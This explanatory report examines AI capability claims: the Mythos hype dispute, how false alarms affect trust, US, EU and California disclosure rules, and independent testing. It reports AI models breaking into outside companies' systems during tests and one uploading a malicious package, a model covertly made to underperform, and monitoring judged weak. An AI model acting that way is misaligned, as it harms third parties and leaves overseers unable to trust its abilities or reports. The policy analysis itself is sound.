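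A rate as low as one in 100,000 is very hard to establish. Even if reviewers find no severe errors, they have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that level. At two minutes each, this would take 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe", just as Presto's success rate depended on what counted as an intervention.

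Doctors need to know the rate of severe errors to decide how carefully to read the summaries. In a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means a severe error about every three months, and a busy doctor might reasonably skim. A rate of one in 1,000 means one every day. Paxton's announcement did not identify any patient who had been harmed, so the evidence of damage is weaker than in Evolv's case.

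Both settlements involved ordinary products, but frontier developers make similar claims when they say a model with dangerous biological knowledge is safe to release because their filters will block misuse. If a filter blocks fewer harmful requests than its developer believes, the remaining risk is larger than the safety assessment allows for, even if the developer has measured the model's abilities accurately.

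### Claude Mythos and the accusation of hype

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous for general release. According to Entrepreneur, the company said Mythos had found thousands of major security flaws and could exploit critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Anthropic let about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, use it so that they could find and repair flaws in their systems first.

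Critics suspected a publicity campaign. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear to obtain rules that would suit it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Mashable that the company's "purposely vague language" hid the evidence needed to support its claims, and asked whether it was seeking more investment. She also pointed out that withholding the model kept independent experts from checking the claims, while Anthropic could present the decision as a public service.

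Some of the published evidence looked weaker on a close reading. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into a complete attack 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for the company's previous model. But the test used a copy of the browser without some of its usual defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

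Anthropic published that lower figure itself, which counts against the theory that it only wanted attention. Its defenders also had a good explanation for the vagueness. A detailed list of unrepaired flaws would have helped criminals, and the company promised to release more data as developers fixed the flaws. Telling business customers that a product is dangerous is also an unusual way to sell it, and withholding a model from most customers means giving up revenue.

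A company's decision to withhold a model is poor evidence of whether the model is dangerous. The company might hold back a truly dangerous model, but it might also hold back an unremarkable one so that nobody could test it. In *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, Forrest (2026) took the existence of one withheld model, Anthropic's Mythos, as sufficient reason to dismiss talk of "AI hype" for good. Settling the dispute required evidence from somebody who had access to Mythos and didn't work for Anthropic.

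*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take control. The institute estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

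*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) said that the evaluation backed up Anthropic's claims. The evaluation supports the central claim, that Mythos was a much better hacker than earlier models, but it did not check Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws in real software. The institute also cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results didn't show whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

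A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, that increase could easily be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

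In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. For someone planning defences, this meant that three doublings would take about 14 months instead of 24. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

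Evidence from real networks came by accident that summer. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mythos 5 is a later model than the Preview, and the incidents don't show how it would perform against strong defences.

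In April, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a problem of people losing control of AI, and not solely as a tool that criminals might misuse. At the time, the argument relied heavily on what Anthropic had said about its own model. The summer's incidents gave it some support, because nobody had asked the models to attack real companies.

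Khlaaf was right that outsiders could not check the claims in April. Anyone who went further and assumed the abilities were invented was wrong. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but that has no bearing on whether Mythos could break into a network. Anthropic later released Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, so it did not keep the technology from its customers for long.

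### Do people stop listening?

The Mythos dispute shows the credibility discount applied to a warning. The hospital example shows how this discount can change a decision even when no one rejects the warning outright. Suppose the security company's claim of a 20% chance of attack is true this time, but the manager has heard false claims before. She averages 20%, the chance if the company is right, and 5%, the chance if it is wrong, weighted by her confidence in the company. With 67% confidence, her estimate is 15%, and she pays for the defence project. With 25% confidence, it is just under 9%, below the 10% threshold, and she doesn't. These confidence levels come from the Bayes' rule calculation for the invoice software firms, with false-claim rates of 5% and 30% respectively.

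Many people believe that warnings about AI are already losing their force in this way. In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AI companies and some of their most alarmed critics have both exaggerated what current models can do. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he fears that people will ignore the real danger when it comes.

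How much people discount warnings depends on what they remember, and they may remember a false alarm even where nobody made a definite prediction. Arguably, few of the warnings have failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within five to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong until 2043. Others called for caution about a model without predicting a disaster. Such a call can be right even if no disaster follows, just as buying fire insurance can be sensible even if the house doesn't burn down.

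Weather forecasting provides the best behavioural evidence that false alarms matter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in places with different records of false warnings. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people, other things being equal, probably because residents had become slower to take shelter. AI warnings differ in that they come from many companies and campaigners instead of one weather service, and the public may wait years to find out whether a warning was right.

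Surveys about AI show little sign of fatigue so far. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* cites a 2024 Ipsos poll in which half the respondents said AI products made them nervous. That share was larger than in 2022, after two years of constant warnings and exaggerated advertising. But nervousness is a vague measure, and people can be nervous about AI because they distrust the companies that make it.

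In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed the public's negative view of AI on "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades. He did not think warnings from AI leaders were the main cause, though he has an interest in this conclusion because he gave some of those warnings himself. He also said that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. If he is right, the public discounts good news about AI as well as bad.

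None of this evidence measures the effect of fraud. A researcher could test that effect by showing half of a large sample the story of Nate's hidden workers, then asking everyone how much they believe a company's warning about a dangerous new model. If the people who saw the story believed the warning less, that would be direct evidence that false product claims weaken true warnings. Without such a study, the idea that fraud makes warnings about AI less credible is plausible, but its support comes from another field.

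### Present harms or future dangers

People who agree that exaggeration is common disagree about how it affects priorities. One camp says it draws attention and money away from harms that AI is causing now. In the Evolv case, which supports their view, a scanner missed a knife. The failure had little to do with superhuman intelligence, and the remedy was ordinary testing before the schools signed contracts. Marcus argues that people neglect cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography because "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention". He adds that predictions of imminent superintelligence acted as free advertising that made the companies richer, persuaded governments that the technology was vital to national survival, and encouraged officials to use unreliable systems in war.

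*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) offers some evidence about who shapes officials' beliefs. It analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI's past and future helped to make some kinds of regulation seem impractical or even anti-American. The study cannot show whether senators would have acted differently had they heard other testimony. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms were still on the agenda.

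People who worry more about real capabilities being dismissed point to the forecasting record, in which AI has usually reached new abilities earlier than most forecasters expected. Preparation takes time. A hospital can't replace its old computers within a month of a model becoming able to break into them, and a legislature may need years to pass a law. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that the industry has inflated valuations and widespread AI washing, but says they coexist with real breakthroughs. It concludes that AI could transform society within years instead of decades, which makes the decisions governments take now unusually important. On this view, the Nate and Presto cases are real, but treating them as a reason to wait for the bubble to burst is dangerous.

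Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in every case. This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle how such warnings affect budgets, which are limited.

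*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) shows how experts set priorities when they compare many risks at once. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations would add no new protections, and once assuming that they would add practical ones.

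Without new protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, came top with 21.5%. With practical protections, five risks stayed above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- inequality and unemployment
- environmental harm

These percentages sound alarming partly because the study defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Together, these thresholds imply a value of $100,000 per life, whereas US government agencies normally use a value above $10 million. A risk can therefore qualify as catastrophic much more easily through financial losses than through deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies, and say the 10% line is only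 a convenient reference point. A bank paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the results.

A false capability claim could affect a ranking like this if it convinced many of the experts before they answered. Fooling a handful of them would hardly matter, because one person moving from 0% to 100% would change the average by less than 0.4 percentage points. If most of them believed the claim, exchanging reasons would not correct the error unless somebody knew that the claim was false. The panel's results give no indication that this happened.

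The study has some bearing on the dispute about priorities. The experts' top five risks before new protections included both false information, a harm that already exists, and dangerous capabilities, so the same people can evidently take both seriously. But an expert can rate all 24 risks severe without giving anything up, while the hospital has $2 million to spend and two projects to consider. To show that inflated claims distort real priorities, someone would need to track safety teams' spending and staffing before and after a claim like the ransomware figure, and nobody has published such a study.

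### When capability is measured too low

Underestimating a model's capabilities can also distort a safety decision. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because training or safeguards had made them trustworthy.

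METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the case for low risk cannot rely much on alignment or monitoring, it depends mostly on measuring capability correctly.

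A model's ability also has to be measured often. Suppose a model would become dangerous at four times its measured ability, which is two doublings away. At the UK institute's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, developers would have a little over nine months to prepare. If the model's true ability is already twice what the test measured, they would have less than five. For comparison, METR's review came out about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to.

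Tests can easily underestimate a model's capabilities even when no one cheats. The AI Security Institute limited how much text Mythos could process in each simulated attack and found that the model was still improving when it reached the limit. In April, Mythos failed at Cooling Tower, a network built to resemble an industrial site. The institute warned that this did not prove Mythos was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment. Readers who ignored the warning would have been falsely reassured for about a month.

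A developer can also deliberately lower a model's test results. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic at first made a newly released model perform worse on requests about building highly capable AI, without telling the user. Anthropic did this to restrict a dangerous use, and after developers and researchers protested, it changed the system to notify users. But an outsider who tested the model before the change might have mistaken its poor answers for the limit of its ability in the skill that matters most for how fast AI could improve itself.

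Readers who have learned from Nate and Presto to discount whatever a company reports are especially likely to miss such errors. Discounting makes sense when a start-up is describing its product to investors. But when a developer says that its model is too weak to be dangerous, they should suspect that the model is more capable than reported.

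## What disclosure rules can reveal

If a company had to publish how it reached its claims, readers wouldn't have to guess as much about how far to discount them. Presto could hardly have advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95% while also disclosing the share of orders that workers overseas typed in. Some economists would expect firms to publish such details without a law, because a firm with good results gains by proving them.

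### Why good firms might disclose without a rule

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* concerned sellers who know how good their products are. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* included a salesman deciding what to tell a buyer. Both economists assumed that a seller can withhold information but cannot lie.

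Suppose three firms sell invoice-reading software that handles 90%, 60% and 30% of invoices without help. Investors know the three figures but not which firm has which, and they value a firm at $1 million per percentage point. If all three keep quiet, investors offer each of them the average, $60 million. The 90% firm can get $90 million by publishing its figure, so it does. Investors then know that a silent firm has either 60% or 30%, and they offer $45 million. The 60% firm now gains $15 million by publishing. That leaves only the 30% firm, so investors can infer its figure even if it stays silent.

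The argument fails if investors can't check the figures. The 30% firm can then announce 90%, the 60% firm has to do the same to keep up, and every firm is back to $60 million. Laws against fraud make voluntary disclosure work better by penalizing false figures, even though they don't require firms to disclose anything.

It also fails if disclosure costs too much. Suppose a convincing test costs $20 million, an unrealistically high price that keeps the arithmetic simple. The 90% firm still publishes, because it keeps $70 million instead of the $60 million it would get by staying silent. But the 60% firm would keep only $40 million by publishing, less than the $45 million it gets by staying silent, so it doesn't publish and investors can no longer tell the two weaker firms apart. If the test cost $35 million, even the best firm would stay silent.

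A good firm may also keep quiet because rivals or attackers would use what it published. Anthropic, for example, had a sound reason not to list the unpatched software flaws Mythos had found. Frontier developers also have reason to hide dangerous abilities from regulators, so if one publishes no biology score, its model may be weak or alarmingly strong.

Finally, a firm may have no results to publish. A rule that requires firms to disclose test results, but doesn't require them to test, gives a founder who is worried about the results a reason not to run the tests.

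Silence is therefore most informative when a firm clearly has the number and could release it safely and with little effort. Presto's interim chief executive called the newer system's efficiency "significantly higher" but declined to give figures, which he presumably had. Rivals might have learned something from the figures, but probably not much, so a reader could reasonably have taken his refusal as mildly bad news.

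### Four questions for three sets of rules

Disclosure laws are supposed to fill these gaps. The main ones differ a good deal in what they would tell a forecaster about capability.

| | US securities law | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose? | Mainly companies with publicly traded shares | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, with extra duties for large companies |
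| Does it cover capability? | Only where it matters to investors | Yes, including test results | Only where it bears on catastrophic risk |
| Does it catch understatement? | Yes, if the statement misleads investors | Partly, through rules on how to test | Yes, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk |
| Who checks? | SEC staff, who read filings, and investors who sue | The European Commission's AI Office, which can test models itself | The state attorney general, who can sue |

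None of them would have required Nate to publish its automation rate, since Nate was private and was not developing a frontier model.

### American securities rules

The SEC has no special definition of a proper AI claim. The nearest thing is a staff statement from June 2024, when Erik Gerding ran the division that reviews company filings. Gerding (2024), in *The State of Disclosure Review*, set out what his staff would look for. They would consider whether a company

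- defines what it means by AI and how the technology could improve its results;
- describes its own material risks instead of using boilerplate, meaning stock phrases that would fit any company;
- discusses its actual or planned use of AI and not "generic buzz";
- has a reasonable basis for what it says about AI's prospects.

The last test comes closest to addressing capability, but a company can meet all four without publishing an accuracy figure. The statement also has no legal force, as it states.

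US law requires SEC staff to review each reporting company's filings at least once every three years, and Gerding said they reviewed about 3,300 companies in fiscal 2023. Staff can send a company questions, and they later publish the letter and the reply. Such questions could have worked quite well on Presto, because a lawyer needs no technical skill to ask what "non-intervention" means. They would work less well on a contaminated benchmark score, because the company may not know that anything is wrong.

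In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstaining, to recommend that companies disclose more about AI, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the recommendation's three parts. Companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose what role, if any, their boards have in overseeing it, and report how AI affects their internal operations and products where those effects are material.

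The committee cited research that found 60% of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk but only 40% disclose anything about it. If the two figures are comparable, at least a fifth of S&P 500 companies think AI matters to investors but disclose nothing about it. According to Crowell & Moring, the committee blamed unclear standards of materiality for both overstatement and underreporting. Its proposals would mostly tell investors where companies use AI and who supervises it, but not how often the AI works.

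SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea the same day. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports his argument that existing rules already require companies to disclose such information if it is material. He is right about the law in many cases, but the company is the first to judge what is material, and outsiders who don't know the automation rate can't tell whether that judgement was reasonable.

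The agency has since been moving towards fewer requirements. In January 2026 Atkins ordered a full review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rulebook for what companies say outside their accounts. *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (Jones Day, 2026) describes a plan to remove requirements that burden companies without much benefit to investors. The enforcement director, David Woodcock, still says he will act against companies that mislead. *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) quotes him in October as wanting "accurate disclosures about material information". The interview was prompted by worry about a possible AI bubble fed by circular deals, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases, rather than by worry about false claims of what the models can do.

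Securities law does cover understatement. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied that it was discussing a merger, and shareholders who sold cheaply because of the denial were able to sue. A listed developer that hid a valuable new ability while its shareholders were selling could face a similar suit. But the law protects investors, so if a developer understates a dangerous ability without affecting the share price, they have no claim, even if the ability endangers other people.

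### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with capability more directly. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes how they tested the model and the results, and must give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Free, open-source models are mostly exempt unless they are among the most powerful.

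The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, even if the founder would rather not know the results. These methods include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each such model. They also agree to test thoroughly enough to find out what a model can really do, and to guard against sandbagging. No American rule described here covers understated capabilities in this much detail. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can choose another way to show that they do.

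Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could start fining developers over these duties on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it also applies to giving the Commission misleading information. The main weakness for forecasters is that most of this documentation goes to officials and business customers. The public usually has no right to find out how many attempts a developer made to get a score.

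### California's SB 53

California's law requires developers to publish more than the EU's does, but it covers fewer models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. If a developer's annual revenue is $500 million or less, the report does not have to include any test results. It must give only a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the model's intended uses and any restrictions.

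Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident counts only if the model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Large developers must also write and follow their own safety frameworks, which explain, among other things, how they decide whether a model is dangerous. A developer that promises little in its framework will find it easy to comply.

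The most relevant clause forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A developer could break the law by calling a dangerous model harmless, or by inventing a dangerous ability to attract publicity. The clause would not normally cover a false claim about a model's skill at mathematics or bookkeeping.

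The clause doesn't cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The legislature added this exception while narrowing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. It seems fair, since an honest laboratory can easily underestimate a new model, but it means that a prosecutor needs evidence of what people inside the company knew. The law gives some protection to employees who might supply that evidence, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation to the attorney general, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Other employees would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

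The penalties are small. The same narrowing cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. Oddly, the ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause mentions only the large ones.

The law's narrow scope is another limit. In its first year, it did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model can break into a company's computers without anyone having to tell the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers the narrow scope a mistake.

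GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify what they disclose. The law handles disclosure better than verification, because it doesn't require anyone to repeat a developer's tests. That may change, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November 2026. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

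### What a capability statement should contain

SB 53 encourages developers to follow "industry best practices" in their reports but doesn't define them. One candidate is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is based on an earlier checklist and on faults that kept appearing in developers' reports. Its items include which version of the model the developer tested and how many times it ran the test. A reader gives each item one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if it partly does, and nothing if it doesn't.

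The score measures how well a developer explained its test. A report could earn full marks for clearly describing a bad test, or even fabricated results. A clear description would still help, since an expert can find a test's flaws only if the developer has described it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three frontier models' reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which items developers would struggle to provide.

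STREAM covers a narrow field, but the cases in earlier sections suggest much the same list for any capability claim:

| What to state | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Meta apparently entered a different version of Maverick on Chatbot Arena from the one it released |
| Number of attempts | GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of a set of hard problems in one run and 17% over two |
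| Human help | Presto counted orders as successes when overseas workers had typed them in |
| Computing power | ProofCouncil's two extra answers cost more than $900 each |
| Who owns the test and has seen it | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to most of the problems it commissioned |
| Failures | OpenAI announced results on 372 problems after trying about 4,000 |

Suppose the invoice-reading firm advertises that its AI "processes invoices with industry-leading accuracy and no manual work". Nobody could prove that false without first arguing about what it means. A statement that others could check might read:

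> In October 2026, version 3.2 of our software read 2,000 invoices, chosen at random from all those our customers sent us that month. It filled in every field correctly on 1,640 of them (82%). It made one attempt at each invoice and used about three cents of computing per invoice. No employee or contractor entered or corrected anything before we marked the results. We designed and ran the test ourselves. We had not trained the software on these invoices. Version 3.1 scored 79% on the same test. Of the 360 failures, 210 were handwritten invoices.

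A customer can test this claim by running 100 similar invoices. If the claim is true, the software will get 60 or fewer right less than once in a million such tests, so a customer who sees that result has strong grounds for complaint. The statement leaves out how many of the 2,000 invoices were handwritten, which a customer who receives only typed ones would want to know. If 300 were handwritten, the software got about 91% of the typed ones right, a better figure to advertise than 82%.

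A safety regulator would need more than the first-attempt figure, because an attacker needs only one success. For a dangerous ability, the developer should also report the best result from many attempts with the safeguards off, and how much effort went into improving that result. A developer that publishes only the first-attempt figure could understate the danger without writing anything false.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

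Atkins mainly objects that companies will write more if they are asked to. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, repeated a 1976 Supreme Court opinion's warning about burying shareholders in "an avalanche" of trivial information. In a March speech (Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*), he said that disclosure "checklists" cannot replace judgment about what is material, and that a "morass of information" could obscure more than it revealed. He has a point about the usual risk warnings, which one company can copy from another. A figure such as "1,640 of 2,000" is much harder to copy because it is either true or false of a particular product. The six items in the table would also fit on half a page. They are useful because they are specific, though I expect lawyers to object to them for the same reason.

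Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. In its *Chamber Letter to SEC on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained of higher compliance costs and more lawsuits from the SEC's cyber and climate rules, without matching value to investors. A $50,000 test costs 5% of revenue for a firm that earns $1 million and 0.01% for one that earns $500 million. SB 53 addresses this by exempting smaller developers from most of its duties. A similar exemption would work badly for ordinary AI products, because most of the companies that US regulators have charged over AI claims are small. A better rule would apply only to firms that advertise a figure. The FTC's substantiation rule already requires them to have evidence for it, so publishing a summary would add little to the cost.

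Fear of lawsuits could still make honest firms say less. SB 53's exception for reasonable mistakes is one answer. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) instead proposes stricter rules, under which the SEC would treat every unsubstantiated AI claim as material and require firms to keep audit trails, records that show how an algorithm produced its results. Treating every such claim as material seems too harsh, since the rule would cover even a bakery's casual claim that AI designed its cakes. Audit trails are a better idea because they could stay private until someone had grounds to request them, and they would make a later denial much harder.

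Companies also say that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Saniger allegedly used this excuse to restrict access to Nate's automation rate. A rival could learn very little about how the software works from a success rate alone, though details of training methods or computing power may reveal more. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the full version for five years, so a false excuse could be exposed later.

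The same law allows redactions for public safety, which is the hardest case. A report that listed exactly which steps in making a biological weapon a model got right would help a terrorist. The developer can usually publish the score, the number of attempts and the effort it made without publishing the questions, and send the rest to officials in confidence. But then the public has to rely on those officials, who may see only a summary. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally, usually every three months, and SB 53 gives it no power to rerun the tests.

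## How independent testing separates real ability from claims

Officials in California can read a developer's summary of its tests, but they can't tell whether the summary is accurate unless someone independent tests the model. An outside test can also mislead if its tasks are unrepresentative or the developer chooses which results are published.

### Designing a sound test

Suppose the invoice-reading firm says its software handles 95% of invoices without human help, and an investor hires a tester to check. The tester and the firm first agree in writing that "handles" means filling in every field correctly, that "invoices" means every invoice the firm's customers receive, and that she will test version 3.2.

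The tester and the vendor also agree on what result would count against the claim. Suppose the tester runs the software on 50 invoices and passes it if it gets at least 45 right. Software that is 95% accurate will pass about 96% of the time, and software that is 80% accurate will pass about 5% of the time. But software that is 90% accurate will pass 62% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence that the true figure is 95% rather than 90%. Distinguishing 95% from 90% as reliably as this test distinguishes 95% from 80% would take about 300 invoices.

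Next she needs representative tasks. She draws the 50 invoices herself, at random, from a month of several customers' post, because the firm would be tempted to pick tidy ones. If a fifth of the customers' invoices are handwritten, about ten of the 50 should be too.

The invoices must also be new to the software. Those that arrived after the firm finished version 3.2 are safest, since that version can't have been trained on them. But if the software runs on the firm's servers, the firm receives every invoice during the test, so the tester can't safely reuse the same 50 to test version 3.3 unless she trusts the firm not to keep copies.

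An independent tester decides before starting how many attempts the software gets and how much human help is allowed, for example one attempt and no help. The surest way to rule out people secretly doing the work is to run the software on a computer with no internet connection.

She then records every failure, including crashes. Suppose the software reads 43 invoices correctly, gets four wrong and crashes on three. It scores 86% and fails. If she left out the crashes, it would score 91% and pass.

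Finally, she publishes the result whatever it is. It helps if she posts the plan publicly beforehand, as medical researchers do when they register a trial, because readers will then notice if no result appears.

If real abilities pass such a test 95% of the time and false ones 5% of the time, a pass raises a forecaster's belief in a claim from 25% to about 86%, and a second pass on fresh invoices raises it to 99%. Breaking a single rule wastes much of this gain:

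| How the test is run | Real abilities that pass | False claims that pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Firms take it up to five times and publish only a pass | Nearly 100% | 23% | 60% |
| Half the firms get the questions in advance and always pass | 98% | 53% | 38% |

### Proofs that a computer can check

Claims about ability are easiest to test in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

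OpenAI's mathematics release shows why independent testing matters. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted the manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the release, but that figure is little evidence of the overall error rate, because nobody can read hundreds of research papers in a day.

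The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. People would have to check the remaining papers, roughly 400 of them. At a week per paper, that would take one expert almost eight years.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was a much larger test of the method. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but the checks meant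 that others did not have to rely on the company's word.

The certificate verifies the theorem but doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but outsiders can't check that by running Lean. A forecaster who wants to know what an AI can prove alone needs a test that excludes human help, as First Proof's did. It also helps if outsiders can run the model themselves. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported the objection that OpenAI had published the proofs but not the model.

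### Why most claims have no such check

Few commercial claims can be checked against a mathematical statement. Nobody has written a formal definition of good customer service, so people must judge the answers, and they disagree. Invoice processing is easier to test because a clerk can establish the right answer, though the clerk's time costs money.

Safety claims are even harder to test, because they are usually claims that something will not happen. Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Testers can disprove this with one successful attempt, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also look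 for weak points instead of trying things at random.

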